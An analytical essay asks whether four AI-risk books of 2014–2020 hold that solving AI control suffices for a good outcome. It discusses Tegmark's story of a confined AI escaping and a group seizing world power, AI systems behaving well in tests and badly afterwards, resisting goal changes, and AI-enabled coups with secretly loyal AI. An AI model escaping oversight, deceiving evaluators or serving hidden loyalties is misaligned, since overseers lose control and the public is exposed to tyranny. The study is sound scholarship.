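# Did the AI risk books of 2014–2020 hold that solving AI control is enough for a good outcome?

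## The question and the four books

A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds human ability in practically every intellectual field. Much of the writing on its dangers concerns the control problem, which is how to make such a machine act as its makers intend. Suppose engineers solve it, and one person owns the machine, which never disobeys. Whether everyone else fares well then depends on what that person wants, which solving the control problem does not determine.

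Four books did much to shape the debate on existential risk from AI, the risk that AI destroys humanity's long-term potential: Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). None of the four authors claims that controlling AI is enough for a good outcome. Tegmark discusses at length what people might do with an obedient superintelligence, which he calls an "enslaved god". Bostrom, Russell and Ord write mostly about machines that escape control and more briefly about the people who might command them.

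### The books and their authors

Bostrom is a philosopher, and in 2014 he directed the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. His early chapters cover the routes to superintelligence and their timing. The middle chapters discuss what a superintelligent agent could do with a large lead, and a long discussion of the control problem begins in chapter 9. In the preface, he says he wrote the book for "an earlier time-slice of myself". He also warns there that many of his points are probably wrong, which matters when an argument rests on a single sentence of his.

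Tegmark is a professor of physics at MIT and, according to Penguin's *Max Tegmark* page, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology. He writes for the general public. *Life 3.0* opens with a short story about a company team that secretly uses a confined AI to pursue the team's own plans. In chapter 5, Tegmark describes a dozen possible futures and asks readers which they want. Asking this raises the question of who owns the AI sooner than asking how to keep a machine safe. A reviewer in *Science*, quoted on Penguin Random House's *Life 3.0* page, treated the book as a complement to Bostrom's more detailed analysis of the path to superhuman AI.

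Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley and the co-author, with Peter Norvig, of a standard AI textbook. He writes for general readers but also hopes to persuade AI specialists to "rethink their fundamental assumptions". The whole book is about AI. The first three chapters explain intelligence, the next three discuss the problems that intelligent machines raise, and the last four propose a new way to build them. Chapter 4, "Misuses of AI", has less to do with the question of the owner than its title suggests. *Book Review*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, lists topics such as surveillance, drones, deepfakes, biased algorithms and job losses, and offers the guess that Russell meant it as "an irrelevant middle chapter". That guess may be unfair, but the listed topics concern the AI of 2019. They show that Russell took misuse seriously, but not what he thought about a superintelligence in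 bad hands.

Ord, an Oxford moral philosopher, came to the subject from work on global poverty. His book covers existential risks of every kind, natural and man-made, including AI. He suspects that AI and biotechnology may threaten humanity more in the coming century than nuclear war or climate change. His main treatment of AI is short, running from page 137 to page 149, and a reader on the forum LessWrong reposted all of it as *The best way so far to explain AI risk*. In *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control*, an extract from the book published in Nautilus, Ord argues that the most plausible existential risk from AI would come from researchers succeeding in their ambition to build agents more intelligent than humans. He wanted a wide readership, so he moved most qualifications into endnotes and appendices.

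Later writers on AI risk treat these books as a group. For example, Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) cites all four, among other works, for the worry about AI catastrophe that it examines. The authors also knew one another. Bostrom thanks Ord, Russell and Tegmark in his acknowledgements, and Tegmark thanks Ord for comments on his manuscript. Russell and Tegmark wrote an article in 2014 with the physicists Frank Wilczek and Stephen Hawking. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on his book, credits Bostrom with a detailed case for taking the risk seriously. The books are therefore not independent sources, and where they agree, one author may have taken the point from another.

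Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) uses some of the same vocabulary for a different purpose. Christian reports how machine-learning researchers try to make systems, mostly ones that already existed, do what people mean. He does not make a general case about superintelligence and the long-term future.

### Necessary, urgent, sufficient

Readers easily confuse three claims about control. The first is that control is necessary for a good outcome. The second is that control is the most urgent task. The third, the sufficiency claim, is that solving the control problem is enough for a good outcome.

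Russell gives an almost textbook statement of the claim of necessity when he writes in his article that "if the risks are not successfully mitigated, there will be no benefits". This implies nothing about what happens once people have mitigated the risks. The best-known statement of urgency is in Bostrom's preface, where he calls the challenge of superintelligence "quite possibly the most important and most daunting challenge humanity has ever faced". He is speaking of the whole challenge, of which control is a part. Even if he meant control alone, ranking it first would not imply that it is the only task. Ord's ranking is broader still, since he argues that the defining challenge of the time is safeguarding humanity's future, which involves much else besides controlling AI.

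A little arithmetic shows how someone can hold that control is necessary and urgent while denying that it is sufficient. If control is necessary, then

P(good outcome) = P(control) × P(good outcome, given control).

Suppose an author puts the chance of solving control at 20% and the chance of a good outcome once it is solved at 70% (both figures are invented). The overall chance of a good outcome is then 14%. Raising the first figure by ten percentage points lifts the total to 21%, while raising the second by ten points lifts it only to 16%. This author should tell everyone to work on control first, and may fill a book with that advice, while believing that a world with solved control still has a 30% chance of going wrong. Someone who holds the sufficiency claim has to put the second figure at or very near 100%.

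A sentence from 1965 comes closer than any of these to the claim that control is enough. The British mathematician Irving Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention humans need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Tegmark quotes the sentence in his opening story. Docility is Good's only condition, but by writing "us" he obscures a difficulty, since he treats several billion people who want different things as a single controller.

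### What the sufficiency claim takes for granted

The claim needs four premises:

1. The AI does what its controller wants.
2. What the controller wants is good.
3. The controller stays the intended one and does not change for the worse.
4. Several controlled AIs do not produce a bad result together.

The controller is the person or group whose wishes the AI carries out. An obedient AI is one that reliably carries out those wishes, whatever they are. Engineers who solve the control problem in its narrow sense deliver only obedience. The other premises concern people and institutions.

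Bostrom allows in chapter 9 that the sponsor of a superintelligence project, whose wishes a controlled system would follow, could be anything from one individual to humanity as a whole. In chapter 5, he distinguishes the number of people who build a system from the number who decide what it is for. The Manhattan Project, which made the first atomic bombs, employed about 130,000 people at its peak. Its scientists answered to the US military, the military to the government, and the government to an electorate of roughly a tenth of the world's adults. A superintelligence project could have a large staff that answers to one person, or a handful of programmers who answer to everybody.

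The word "alignment" obscures this point because it means agreement between an AI's goals and a chosen standard, which may be one person's wishes, everyone's preferences, or what is morally right. An AI that agrees perfectly with a tyrant is aligned by the narrowest of these standards. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell asks for a wider one, under which machines by their construction "respond to human values and needs". A writer who counts control as solved only when the machine serves a good standard has included the second premise in the definition of success, which makes the sufficiency claim nearly true by definition. The premise remains entirely open if solving control requires only that the machine obey.

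A well-meaning controller may also lose the AI to someone else. Bostrom expects that a powerful state would try to acquire a promising foreign project by espionage, theft, bribery or conquest, and an obedient AI would presumably serve its new owner just as well. The controlling group may shrink, too. In chapter 5, Bostrom imagines a hundred people, of whom sixty seize power from the rest. Nothing then stops thirty-five of the sixty from shutting out the other twenty-five, or twenty of those thirty-five from shutting out the other fifteen. He offers this as a reason for restraint, since each of the hundred can foresee this process and so has reason to uphold the rules. But this restraint works because conspirators need one another, and they would need one another much less if they had an obedient superintelligence.

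The fourth premise is the easiest to overlook, because it can fail even when every machine follows its instructions and no controller means harm. Bostrom's account of the 2010 Flash Crash is a small-scale example. Trading programs sold contracts to one another in a loop, other programs treated the high volume as a sign of a healthy market and sold faster, and a trillion dollars briefly disappeared. The programs were following their instructions. Bostrom calls the episode a digression and says it posed a fundamentally different kind of threat from superintelligence, so it illustrates how the premise can fail but not how likely that is.

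If a premise fails, the harm depends on whether anyone can correct the mistake afterwards. Bostrom calls a lead large enough to allow complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage", and in chapter 5 he shows how a modest head start could grow into one. Suppose a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to the crossover, the point at which the system does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead then finishes three months before its rival reaches the crossover. A six-month lead would not be unusual, since the runner-up trailed by one to sixty months in the six twentieth-century technology races that Bostrom tabulates, from the fission bomb to the multiple-warhead missile. The winner could use its advantage to set up what he calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making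 agency at the top, which he notes could be a democracy or a tyranny.

Lock-in is a state of the world that those who live in it can no longer change. Ord counts some forms of it as existential catastrophes, along with extinction, because humanity might get "locked into a failed world with no way back". If a tyrant had an obedient superintelligence and no rivals, the usual ways a tyranny ends (revolt, defeat in war, perhaps even the tyrant's death) might all be unavailable.

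Which premises matter depends on whether one project wins or many advance together. If one project gains a decisive strategic advantage, its AI has no rivals to interact with, and whether control is enough depends on who the controller is and on the controller's character. If many projects advance together, no single bad controller can dictate the future, and the danger comes instead from what the AIs do to one another and to the people caught between them. An author who thinks a single winner is likely therefore has more reason to write about tyrants than one who expects many projects.

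### What the texts can show

Different parts of a book support different conclusions about what its author believed. A definition of the control problem shows what the author would count as success, and so which premises the author treats as part of the problem. Scenarios are weaker evidence than they seem, because a writer who describes a tyrant with an obedient machine thinks this is conceivable but may also think it very unlikely. The best evidence is an explicit warning about whoever controls the AI, especially if the author says it would apply even if the control problem were solved. Proposed designs are harder to interpret, because an engineer who proposes an AI that weighs everyone's preferences may be guarding against a selfish owner or may have purely technical reasons. Models and probability estimates show which dangers an author thought worth quantifying. Recommendations show an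 author's priorities, but the arithmetic above showed that these are compatible with either answer to whether solving control is enough. Later statements show what an author believed when making them, which may differ from what the author believed when writing the book.

If a book doesn't mention the risk of an AI's owner having bad intentions, that is weak evidence that its author thought control was enough. The omission is informative only to the extent that an author who thought so would be more likely to leave the risk out than one who doubted it. Russell wanted to convince sceptical colleagues that machines could escape control at all. In a chapter with that purpose, either kind of author would be likely to leave the risk out, so the omission tells us almost nothing. Ord may also have put a qualification in an endnote rather than in the main text. Chapter 8 of Bostrom's book shows why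 inferring beliefs from omissions is risky. He describes three "malignant failure modes" of a superintelligence project and doesn't include an owner with bad intentions, but he closes the chapter by saying that the list is incomplete.

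## What each book counts as solving control

Whether solving control is enough for a good outcome depends on what an author means by solving it, and the four authors mean different things, sometimes within one book. For example, an engineer who builds a superintelligence that does exactly what its owner wants has solved the control problem as Bostrom defines it in chapter 9 of his book, but she may have built the wrong machine according to the principles Russell proposes.

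### Service to a sponsor

Bostrom gives his shortest definition of the control problem in the preface, as "the problem of how to control what the superintelligence would do". He doesn't say who would control it. Just before this, he writes that people could in principle build a superintelligence "that would protect human values", so a reader may assume he means control on humanity's behalf.

In chapter 9, Bostrom first asks whether people could arrange the start of an intelligence explosion (a very fast rise from human-level AI to superintelligence) so that the result is at least "somewhere in the class of broadly acceptable outcomes". He then asks "more specifically" how the sponsor of a project can ensure that it produces a superintelligence that "would realize the sponsor's goals". These are different questions, because a superintelligence could realize its sponsor's goals and still produce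 an outcome that hardly anyone else finds acceptable.

Bostrom analyses the sponsor's difficulty as what economists call a principal–agent problem, in which one party (the principal) appoints another (the agent) to act in the principal's interest, but the agent may not do so. A superintelligence project faces two such problems. In the first, the sponsor is the principal, and the scientists and programmers are the agents. This problem arises mostly during development, and Bostrom thinks there are many ways of dealing with it, such as background checks on key staff, version control for the software and oversight by several independent monitors. These safeguards slow the work down, so a project in a close race may skimp on them.

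In the second agency problem, the project is the principal and the superintelligence is the agent. This problem arises mainly once the system is running. The usual approach of testing before release fails because a system capable of strategic planning could behave well during the tests and badly afterwards. In a summary box, Bostrom calls only this second problem "the control problem". He divides methods for solving it into capability control, which limits what the superintelligence can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants to do. Developers could combine some of these methods, but others are incompatible with each other.

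Bostrom does not ask in either agency problem whether the sponsor's own aims are good. The sponsor's interests are the standard, and failure means that the programmers or the machine depart from them. A dictator who funds a project would therefore solve both problems if loyal programmers built him a superintelligence that made him ruler of the world. If one of the programmers worked out what the machine was for and secretly sabotaged the code, the dictator would have an agency problem again, since Bostrom's own example is a "disloyal employee" who sabotages the project. The background checks would help to keep such people out.

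Bostrom leaves out the relation between the sponsor and everyone else. This is also an agency problem whenever the sponsor claims to act for other people, as governments do. He allows for the sponsor to be humanity as a whole, which would remove the problem, but humanity can't hire programmers or approve a budget. Some government or committee would have to do so on its behalf, and people would then have to ask whether that body was serving them.

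Bostrom also takes the sponsor's point of view when he discusses a balance of power among several AIs. He grants that it might stop any one of them from taking over the world, but objects that a principal who relies on it "risks sacrificing a large portion of her potential influence". He compares her to a billionaire who endows a foundation and lets a random word generator choose its mission, which he says is no threat to the species but wastes an opportunity. People who distrust the billionaire might see her loss of influence as the main benefit.

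Bostrom still left room to criticise a sponsor's aims. In chapter 8 he describes "mind crime", in which a superintelligence might create trillions of conscious simulations of people, perhaps to study human psychology, and destroy them when it no longer needs them. He introduces this as a failure mode "especially" for a project "whose interests incorporate moral considerations", which suggests that a project without moral concerns might not have failed at all. But he also says the outcome might be equivalent to genocide, a judgement that doesn't depend on what any project wanted.

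Bostrom's motivation selection methods also include indirect normativity, in which the builders give the AI a way of working out the right goal instead of stating the goal themselves. One candidate, discussed in chapter 13, is coherent extrapolated volition, or what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. A sponsor may therefore choose a good goal, but a sponsor who chooses a bad one and gets an AI that pursues it has still solved the control problem of chapter 9.

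### Who "we" are

Tegmark treats how to give an AI our goals and whose goals to give it as separate questions, each with its own section in chapter 7. He begins with "friendly AI", a term he takes from the AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for AI whose goals agree with ours. Building it involves three unsolved subproblems: making an AI learn our goals, adopt them and retain them.

To learn people's goals, an AI has to work out why they act as they do, since they rarely say everything they want. In Tegmark's example, a passenger who tells a self-driving car to reach the airport as fast as possible may arrive "chased by helicopters and covered in vomit". One approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers goals from behaviour. An AI that watches a firefighter carry a baby out of a burning building might conclude that she values the baby's life above her own comfort, or that she was cold.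 Tegmark hopes that many observations of many people would rule out the silly explanations.

An AI could learn human goals without adopting them, just as a person can understand a politician's goals without sharing them. Getting an AI to adopt human goals is difficult because an early system is too simple to understand them, and a later one may be powerful enough to stop people from changing the goals it already has. Parents have years in which a child is clever enough to understand them and still open to persuasion, but a rapidly improving AI might pass through this stage in days or hours. Some researchers therefore work on "corrigibility", which would make an AI indifferent to people switching it off and altering its goals.

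Tegmark thinks retention is the hardest of the three. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that an AI would protect its goals as it grew more capable, because a system with different goals would be worse at achieving the present ones. Tegmark says this argument is central to the friendly-AI vision of Yudkowsky and others, which he summarizes roughly as the view that "we're all set" if a self-improving AI learns and adopts our goals. He disputes this view, which sounds very like the sufficiency claim. He objects that an AI with the goal of getting as many souls as possible into heaven might discover that there are no souls. Similarly, a robot that ants had built to improve their anthills might lose interest in anthills once it was much cleverer than the ants.

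These objections concern whether the AI will keep doing what its controller wants. They don't address who the controller is, a question Tegmark openly postpones. He also moves from "our goals" to "your goals", and in describing inverse reinforcement learning he says the AI tries to satisfy the goals of "its human owner". Engineers could solve all three subproblems for a single owner. If that owner were a tyrant, solving retention would make matters worse by removing the chance that the AI would outgrow the tyrant's goals.

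In the next section Tegmark takes up the question he had postponed, which is whose goals a superintelligence should have, given how much the goals of Adolf Hitler, Pope Francis and Carl Sagan differ. He says that people need to solve both this ethical problem and the goal-alignment problem before anyone develops superintelligence. He compares a perfectly obedient superintelligence to Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, "on steroids". It would have no moral compass and would carry out its owner's goals "whatever they may be". He adds that people must solve goal alignment to have "the luxury of arguing about what goals to select". He therefore holds that alignment in this sense is necessary but not sufficient for a good outcome.

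Tegmark offers four principles as a start on the ethical problem. The first is that there should be as many positive experiences and as little suffering as possible. The second is that experiences should be diverse. The third is that conscious beings should be free to pursue their own goals unless a more important principle overrides this. The fourth is that the future should be compatible with what most people today would call happy, and incompatible with what nearly everyone today would call terrible. An AI that obeys a tyrant could easily violate the third principle. But Tegmark admits that even widely accepted principles are hard to put into a form that an AI could use. He also doubts how much say people today should have over the future, since few of them would want to be governed by the moral views of 1,500 years ago.

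### Everyone's preferences

In his preface, Russell describes the problem of control as "retaining absolute power over machines that are more powerful than us". In chapter 1 he asks how people can ensure that such machines never have power over them. If this condition is read literally, a world ruled by a dictator with an obedient superintelligence meets it, because the dictator holds the power over people rather than any machine.

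In chapter 7 Russell proposes a more demanding standard. He rejects what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and it pursues that objective as well as it can. He replaces it with three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to realize human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
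3. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

By "preferences" Russell means everything a person might care about. If you could watch detailed films of two lives you might lead, your choice between them would show your preferences. The second principle, that the machine is uncertain about those preferences, is there for safety. A machine that is certain of its objective will ignore people who shout at it to stop, because its plan is the best one by that objective. An uncertain machine will infer that people would switch it off only if it were acting against their preferences. It is designed to avoid that, so it has a reason to let them.

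Russell's first principle matters most for the question of whose interests count. He wants the machine to predict the preferences of billions of people, with a separate model for each person, and to satisfy them as far as possible. Since not everyone can be "Emperor of the Universe", the machine has to trade one person's preferences off against another's. For the time being, he says, it seems reasonable to treat everyone equally. Later in the book he returns to this trade-off and considers, among other designs, a machine loyal only to its owner.

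A machine that treated everyone equally would serve a tyrant poorly, because it would weigh the preferences of millions of victims against his. It also wouldn't simply copy bad behaviour. If it watched an official take bribes to pay for his children's education, Russell expects it to learn that the official wants his children educated, and to find a way to help that doesn't harm others. He adds that machines may need to treat people differently if they enjoy the suffering of others. Russell's standard for solving control therefore already includes much of the premise that what the controller wants is good.

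In chapter 8 Russell sketches the kind of theorem he would like someone to prove. It would show that a machine of a given design will very probably do nearly as much good for humans as any machine with the same computing power and physical abilities could. If its assumptions held in the real world, this theorem would nearly establish the sufficiency claim for machines of that design. Russell warns that such a proof may succeed only because "the definition of safety is too weak". A proof that a machine always obeys its owner would have this weakness.

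The theorem also wouldn't ensure that anyone builds the machine. Russell offers his principles as a guide for researchers and developers, and a government that wanted a machine that favored some people over others could ignore them. When critics ask "Whose values are you going to put in?", he answers that he doesn't want to put in anyone's, since the machine would learn each person's preferences. This is a good reply to the worry that programmers will impose their own tastes, but it doesn't settle who decides that the machine should count everyone's preferences, and that person could decide otherwise.

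Ord also takes humanity's interests as his standard. In chapter 5 of *The Precipice*, in the passage reposted as *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, he begins from the fact that humanity controls its own fate and could lose that control to a more intelligent machine. He says people might keep control by building systems that "always obey human commands", or systems that are free to do as they like but have goals that "align perfectly with our own". When he explains why alignment is difficult, he uses "human values" to mean the values of humanity. Even if an AI could infer one person's values from behaviour, he says, values differ between people and change over time, and people are often unsure of their own. Nobody knows how to combine all this into one representation, and any attempt in the near term would produce "only a flawed copy", with important things missing.

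Ord says that even this is "something of a best-case scenario", because it assumes that the builders are trying to align the system with human values. Some developers will care more about winning wars or maximizing profits. This shows what he means by "aligned". If a general's AI won wars exactly as the general intended, it would satisfy Bostrom's sponsor, but it would not be aligned in Ord's sense, because it was never meant to serve human values.

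### Obedience or humanity's good

"Solving control" can mean making the AI obey its controller. Anyone who claims that this is enough for a good outcome then has to explain why the controller will be good. It can also mean making the AI serve humanity's good. The claim is then true almost by definition, though things could still go wrong if, for instance, someone less careful built a stronger rival. This version of the claim is also not much use, because it leaves open how to make sure that the AI serves humanity rather than whoever paid for it.

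If the invented figures from the earlier arithmetic are for mere obedience, the chance of solving control is 20%, the chance of a good outcome after that is 70%, and the overall chance is 14%. If an author instead counts control as solved only when the obedient AI also leads to a good outcome, the chance of solving control falls to 14% and the chance of a good outcome after that rises to 100%, but the overall chance is still 14%. The risk of a bad controller now lowers the first figure instead of the second. Two people could therefore disagree about whether control is enough while agreeing about everything that might go wrong.

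The main danger is changing what "solving control" means halfway through an argument. Someone might show that engineers can make a machine obey, call this solving control, and then promise the benefits of a machine that serves everyone. Later writers have tried to prevent this by using separate terms. Korinek and Balwit's *Aligned with Whom* distinguishes direct alignment, which concerns the goals of whoever operates a system, from social alignment, which concerns its effects on society. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* separates the technical problem of making AIs act on an intended set of values from the normative problem of choosing those values. Both distinctions are useful, but they are not the same. If an AI faithfully served a whole society whose majority wanted to keep slaves, the problem would be its values rather than its operator.

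Bostrom's chapter 9 is at the obedience end of the scale, although his preface and his chapter on choosing goals lean toward the other end. His definition leaves out the sponsor's aims, so he can't be relying on it to guarantee a good outcome. Any evidence that he thought control was enough would have to come from what he says elsewhere about sponsors and operators. Tegmark's three subproblems are also at the obedience end if "our goals" means "the owner's goals", as he sometimes takes it to mean. But he treats the choice of goals as a second problem that people must solve, so his narrow definition doesn't mislead.

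Russell's principles are close to the other end. In the preface he offers a way to "ensure that machines remain beneficial to humans, forever". This claims less than it seems to about whether solving control is sufficient, because a machine that follows his first principle is beneficial to humans by design. He also slips towards the narrower meaning in chapter 7, where one of his reasons for optimism is that there are strong economic incentives to build systems that adapt to "user preferences and intentions". A company has an obvious reason to please its users, but much less reason to please the people its users harm. Russell's shift illustrates Dale and Saad's point that agreement on "human preferences" as the target is partly verbal, because the phrase is so flexible. The difference between serving the user and serving humanity doesn't show at first in chapter 8, because Russell starts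 with one human and one robot, so the user is the only person there is.

In chapter 6, Russell wishes that the sceptics would come up with a "foolproof (and evil-proof) solution to the control problem". He would not have needed the parenthesis if a solution had to be evil-proof to count as one, so he seems to have thought that people could solve control and still leave the result open to abuse. The remark is limited evidence, though, because he makes it in passing, in a sentence about something else.

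Ord uses both meanings within a few lines. He writes of systems that obey human commands, the narrow sense, and of systems whose goals align with "our own", the wide sense. A system of the first kind could be obeying a general, while one of the second kind should not serve a general against everyone else. He presents both as ways for humanity to keep control of its future, but obedience does this only if the people giving the commands act for humanity. Near the end of the passage, he writes that humanity's survival with its potential intact "may depend on" whether people learn to "align and control" AI systems in time. Aligning them in the wide sense would address much of what could go wrong with a bad controller, but controlling them in the narrow sense would address none of it.

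## Tegmark's scenarios of an obedient superintelligence

Of the four authors, Tegmark says the most about what people might do with an obedient superintelligence. In the prelude and chapters 4 and 5 of *Life 3.0*, he describes several futures in which the machine does what its controller wants, and some of them are horrible.

### The Omega Team

The prelude is a short story about the Omega Team, a small group inside a technology company. The team builds an AI called Prometheus that is very good at programming other AIs, and so at improving itself. The chief executive chose the members for their idealism and ambition as well as their talent, and they believe that if they don't do this first, someone less idealistic will. They keep Prometheus in a server room with no internet connection, and it can communicate only by sending messages and documents to a computer the team controls.

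Prometheus starts work on a Friday morning and redesigns itself several times before nightfall. The team first uses it to earn money from small online jobs, doubling the sum every eight hours until they make about a million dollars a day. Then it makes animated series, and within two months the team's media company has overtaken Netflix. Engineers around the world build the hardware that Prometheus designs, believing that the research reports they receive come from colleagues at other sites. The team's news channels win people's trust and, after about two years, start to change their opinions. Parties that the team secretly backs win elections on promises such as tax cuts, free trade and lower military spending, all of which weaken national governments. An alliance of the team's companies gradually takes over the governments' work. Carefully planned coups or uprisings remove the few dictators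 who hold out. By the end one group runs the planet, and Tegmark closes by asking what the group's plan is.

In chapter 4 Tegmark says he doesn't know. Most voters in the story think life is getting better, but the same events could all happen if the chief executive were planning something monstrous. The takeover needs thousands of helpers, but hardly any of them know what they are taking part in, so they couldn't refuse.

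A scenario like this can show that an outcome is possible and how it might come about, but not how likely it is. Adding detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. For the Omegas' chief executive to become a world tyrant, one company has to get far ahead in secret, Prometheus has to stay confined, the takeover has to work, and the chief executive has to be a tyrant. If each of these had an even chance given the ones before it, which is probably generous, the whole story would have a one in sixteen chance. Tegmark claims only that his scenarios are possible. He writes that they mainly show how "clueless" people are about what will happen, and that he chose dramatic ones because people should take precautions against anything they can't show to be extremely unlikely. He adds that he knows at least one respected AI researcher who regards each of them as a real possibility, which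 is a weak standard.

He also thinks Prometheus would very probably escape the Omegas' control, even if its goal were to help humanity flourish, because it could do that faster without their interference. He compares it to an adult whom a group of five-year-olds have locked in a cell and asked for help. A critical review in New Left Review slightly overstates his claim, saying he insists that Prometheus would be bound to escape sooner or later. If he is right, in most worlds that begin like the Omega story, the humans lose control before any of them can become a tyrant.

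This doesn't save the claim that solving control is enough, because that claim is about worlds where humans keep control. A single possible counterexample refutes the claim that solving control always leads to a good outcome. Testing the weaker claim, that solving control makes a good outcome very likely, requires an estimate of how often such counterexamples would occur, and Tegmark doesn't give one in these chapters.

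### Police who never refuse

In a section of chapter 4 called "Totalitarianism", Tegmark supposes that the chief executive has long-term goals like Hitler's or Stalin's. The executive may have always had these goals and hidden them until he had the power to act on them, or he may have begun with noble goals and changed. On the second possibility, Tegmark quotes Lord Acton's 1887 warning that absolute power corrupts absolutely.

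From there, tyranny would take only a few more steps. Intelligence agencies have tried to record all electronic communications for possible later analysis, and Prometheus could understand them all. It could work out what most people were thinking and doing, and where they were, from emails, calls, card payments, cameras and phone locations. The chief executive could then require everyone to wear a "security bracelet", on the pretext of fighting crime or rescuing people who fall ill. The bracelet would upload its wearer's position, state of health and conversations. It would punish lesser offences with electric shocks or injections that cause pain or paralysis, and kill anyone who tried to take it off. If the chief executive didn't care about public approval, he could move faster by releasing a slow-acting lethal pathogen and announcing that only the bracelet supplied the antidote.

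Tegmark argues that human police may refuse an order such as killing everyone in a demographic group, but an automated force would carry it out. He says people would find it virtually impossible to overthrow a state with such a force.

The argument works because rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. Suppose an order to massacre a minority has to pass through ten commanders, and each has a one-in-five chance of refusing, independently of the others (the figures are invented). The chance that all ten obey is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If obedient machines replace nine of the commanders, it rises to 80%, and if they replace all ten, the order is certain to be carried out. Real commanders, however, watch one another. If the other nine copied the first, the chance would already be 80%, and replacing those nine would change nothing. How much protection a society loses by automating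 its police therefore depends on how independently its police now decide whether to obey. The Holocaust, in which large numbers of police and soldiers followed orders, shows that this protection can be very weak.

Disobedience has sometimes been a strong safeguard, though. In chapter 5, Tegmark says that the world might already have had a nuclear war without the "heroic acts" of people such as the Soviet officers Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov. Arkhipov opposed firing a nuclear torpedo in 1962, and Petrov judged in 1983 that a warning of an American missile attack was false. Tegmark doesn't connect these cases with his argument about the police, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the general question of whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons can leave room for this kind of disobedience.

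The possibility of refusal also restrains rulers when no one refuses, because a ruler who expects the army to refuse an order may not give it. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a government can't antagonize its security forces too much, or do too much harm to the part of the population they come from. Automation weakens this restraint and makes open refusal less likely. It could also weaken the threat of revolution, since a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it put pressure on the government.

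Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, work out the same mechanism in more detail. They describe three things that would make a coup easier. The leaders of an institution could make its AI workforce loyal to themselves alone, someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people could gain exclusive access to AI that is useful for seizing power. Their summary on the Effective Altruism Forum starts, as Tegmark's argument does, from the fact that even dictators now rely on soldiers and civil servants.

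The Omegas have exclusive access to Prometheus, and the tyrannical chief executive's automated police are loyal to him alone. Tegmark's story doesn't go as far as secret loyalty, where the AI that an elected government orders for its army could seem to respect the law while covertly serving a small group. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Davidson and colleagues' comparison of such a system to a human spy. Unlike a spy, the system could multiply, because developers could derive an entire AI workforce from a few compromised systems.

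The scenarios Davidson and colleagues describe also require much less advanced technology than Tegmark's. In the *AI-enabled coups* summary, they consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. They think a coup could happen even in an established democracy, and that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects are the most likely to attempt one. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use their own AI systems internally, describes a hypothetical case that closely resembles the Omega story, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next system and gradually use it to gather power. It adds that a company could also acquire such power unintentionally if governments came to depend on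 its AI for critical operations.

These later works are also arguments, so they don't make a tyranny of this kind more certain. But they show that the argument about the police doesn't depend on the least plausible parts of Tegmark's story, such as the secret lead and the weekend in which Prometheus surpasses its makers.

A comment on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* contains a serious objection. Anyone who attempts such a coup has to trust the AI to seize power and can't easily use humans to keep it under control, so an AI with aims of its own could take power for itself. This lowers the chance that a coup would end with a human dictator, but it doesn't support the claim that solving control is enough for a good outcome, because it assumes that the AI may not obey. If engineers had solved control, the plotter could trust the AI. Making AI more obedient would therefore make coups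 less risky for the people who attempt them.

Engineers might instead build automated police that refuse unlawful orders. This could work, but such police would no longer simply obey. The engineers would have to decide which orders the machines should refuse and make sure that nobody could secretly remove the restriction.

Someone else might also seize an automated force. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists a dictator with a totally loyal force of drones and robots as a danger, but it also warns that people could take over AI-controlled militaries through backdoors, insiders or cyberwarfare. A tyrant's hold on power might thus be less secure than Tegmark suggests, though whoever replaced him would have the same police. Tegmark describes a cruder takeover, in which armed agents raid the Omegas' headquarters without warning, arrest the team for threatening national security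 and take Prometheus for government use. They say they are federal agents, but they may work for a foreign government or a competitor. Even a noble chief executive may therefore not be the one who decides how to use the machine.

### The enslaved god

In the "enslaved god" scenario of chapter 5, people keep a superintelligence confined and use it to produce technology and wealth. The Omega story leads to this scenario if Prometheus never escapes and the team never releases it. Tegmark sees the appeal, since humanity could eliminate much suffering and still run its own affairs. He says some AI researchers working on "the control problem" appear to be aiming for this by default. He quotes Tom Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who said in 2015 that machines are our slaves. If solving control were enough for a good outcome, this scenario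 would have to be a good one.

Tegmark writes that whether an obedient superintelligence would be good for humanity "would obviously depend" on whoever controls it. The controllers could create a world without disease, poverty or crime, or one in which they live like gods and use other people as sex slaves or gladiators. He compares them to the man in stories who gains power over an all-powerful genie. His one-line description of the scenario in the chapter's table also includes this dependence on the controllers. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), a summary for the Future of Life Institute, repeats that description.

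If several groups each had an enslaved god, whoever thought theirs was the most powerful would be tempted to strike first. The weaker side would be tempted to relax its control of its AI in order to catch up, which might let the AI escape. An owner who has solved control can therefore still have a reason to relax it. Later in the chapter, Tegmark describes a similar danger with far less intelligent machines. Two superpowers each build billions of small drones that kill anyone who isn't wearing that side's identity tag. If war breaks out by accident, the drones follow their instructions and kill everybody, because nobody is wearing both tags.

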